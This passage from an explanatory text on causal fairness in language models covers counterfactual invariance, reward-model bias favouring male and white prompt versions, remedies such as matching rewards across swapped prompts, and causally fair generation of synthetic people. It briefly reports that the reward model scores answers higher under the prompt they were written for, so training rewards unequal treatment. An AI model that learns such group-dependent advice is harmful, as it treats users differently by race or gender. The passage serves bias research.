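Demir and colleagues train language models to respond consistently when race and gender should not matter. They start from Kusner and colleagues' definition and restate it for prompts. Let x and x′ be two versions of a prompt that differ only in the words for race or gender, and let H(Y) be the parts of an answer Y that matter, such as its advice, assumptions and tone. A model has counterfactual invariance if

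P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

for every h. This allows harmless differences in wording, but it holds everything else in the prompt fixed. The model that rejected both Anna and Daniel would satisfy it, although it is not counterfactually fair.

Developers often train a language model by having it write several answers to a prompt, scoring them with a second model, called a reward model, and making high-scoring answers more likely. When Demir and colleagues gave their reward model the same answer under both versions of a prompt, it scored the answer higher under the male version in 74% of comparisons and under the white version in 69%. It also scored answers slightly higher under the version for which the language model had written them, which rewards the language model for treating the groups differently. Ordinary training made a small language model more helpful but also increased the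 differences between groups.

The researchers tried four remedies. One trains the model to predict the same next word for both versions of a prompt. This worked well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but not on longer answers. When a white user and a Black user asked how to save money, both answers began by saying that race does not determine success, but only the Black user got suggestions about Black-led banks, churches and mentors.

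The most successful remedy compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let y be an answer to x, and y′ an answer to x′. Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, and let τ swap the race or gender words in an answer. The method tries to reduce

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E stands for the average over possible answers. If x is the woman's version, the first term compares the answers to her with the answers to the man, rewritten for a woman. If the reward model scores every answer to her prompt two points higher, both averages rise by two and the difference stays the same.

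Three language models rated the answers for consistent advice, tone and assumptions, and this method scored best overall. It also kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But all four remedies only slowed the growth of bias during training, and none kept the model as consistent as it had been at the start.

The method also matches average rewards, not the advice itself. If a model told women to save and men to invest, and both answers earned the same rewards, the formula would give zero. The judges might notice such a difference, but their individual ratings were unreliable. Their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.26, where 1 is perfect, on the starting model's answers to prompts that should get the same response.

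### Comparing generated people with real populations

When a language model makes up a person, it also chooses features such as education and income, so a tester cannot simply hold these fixed. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compares generated people with survey data, using the direct, indirect and spurious effects described earlier. To study race and marijuana use, for example, Plečko repeats the analysis while the model supplies more and more of the data:

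1. The model receives real people's race, sex, age, education and income, and supplies only their marijuana use.
2. It receives only their race, sex and age, and supplies the rest.
3. It makes up everything.

If an effect changes at the first step, the change comes from how the model links marijuana use to the other features. Further changes at the second step come from the education and income the model generates.

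Plečko tested ten models with three American surveys from 2023. In one survey, Black and Hispanic people were less likely than white people to use marijuana monthly, with a direct effect of −3.8 percentage points. When Gemma 3 27B supplied education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect was +4.3 points. Depending on the model, 7% to 44% of the effects that put the protected group at a disadvantage in the surveys reversed in the generated data.

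This shows where a model misrepresents a population, but a model that matched the surveys perfectly would reproduce every existing disparity. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, therefore let the user choose which effects to remove. For example, an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service might supply each applicant's sex and age, and choose to remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the effect that passes through education. The system adjusts real population data according to a causal graph, draws an applicant's details from the adjusted data, and tells the language model to write a story that includes them.

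The researchers prove that if the causal assumptions are right and the system removes every effect of sex, it will generate the same distribution of features for men and women of the same age. If a user instead supplies age, education and salary and asks for the person's sex, the answer will depend only on age.

The researchers tested the system with four language models, three surveys and an artificial population. Removing all the effects reduced the average gap between groups from 6.6 to 0.5 percentage points for final outcomes such as diabetes, and from 8.7 to 0.6 points for intermediate ones such as income. In the artificial population, the shares of women and men earning less than $50,000 differed by 9.3 points. Keeping the effects that pass through education left a gap of about 4.2 points.

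The results were similar across language models, mainly because the models only had to write the applicants' details into a story, not choose them. At least 98.7% of the details appeared correctly in the stories. The system therefore does not change how a language model would judge a real résumé.

It also needs representative data and a credible causal graph. A language model can suggest the graph, but the best one tested, ChatGPT 6 Astra, exactly matched the researchers' own graphs in only 85% of attempts. Some mismatches involved questions with no clear right answer, such as whether working hours affect the type of employer or the other way round.

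When the system adjusts a person's record, it keeps the person's rank among similar people, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in the lending example. If the system removes every effect, the group distributions do not depend on the assumption that rank is preserved, but any claim about what a particular person's record would have been does.
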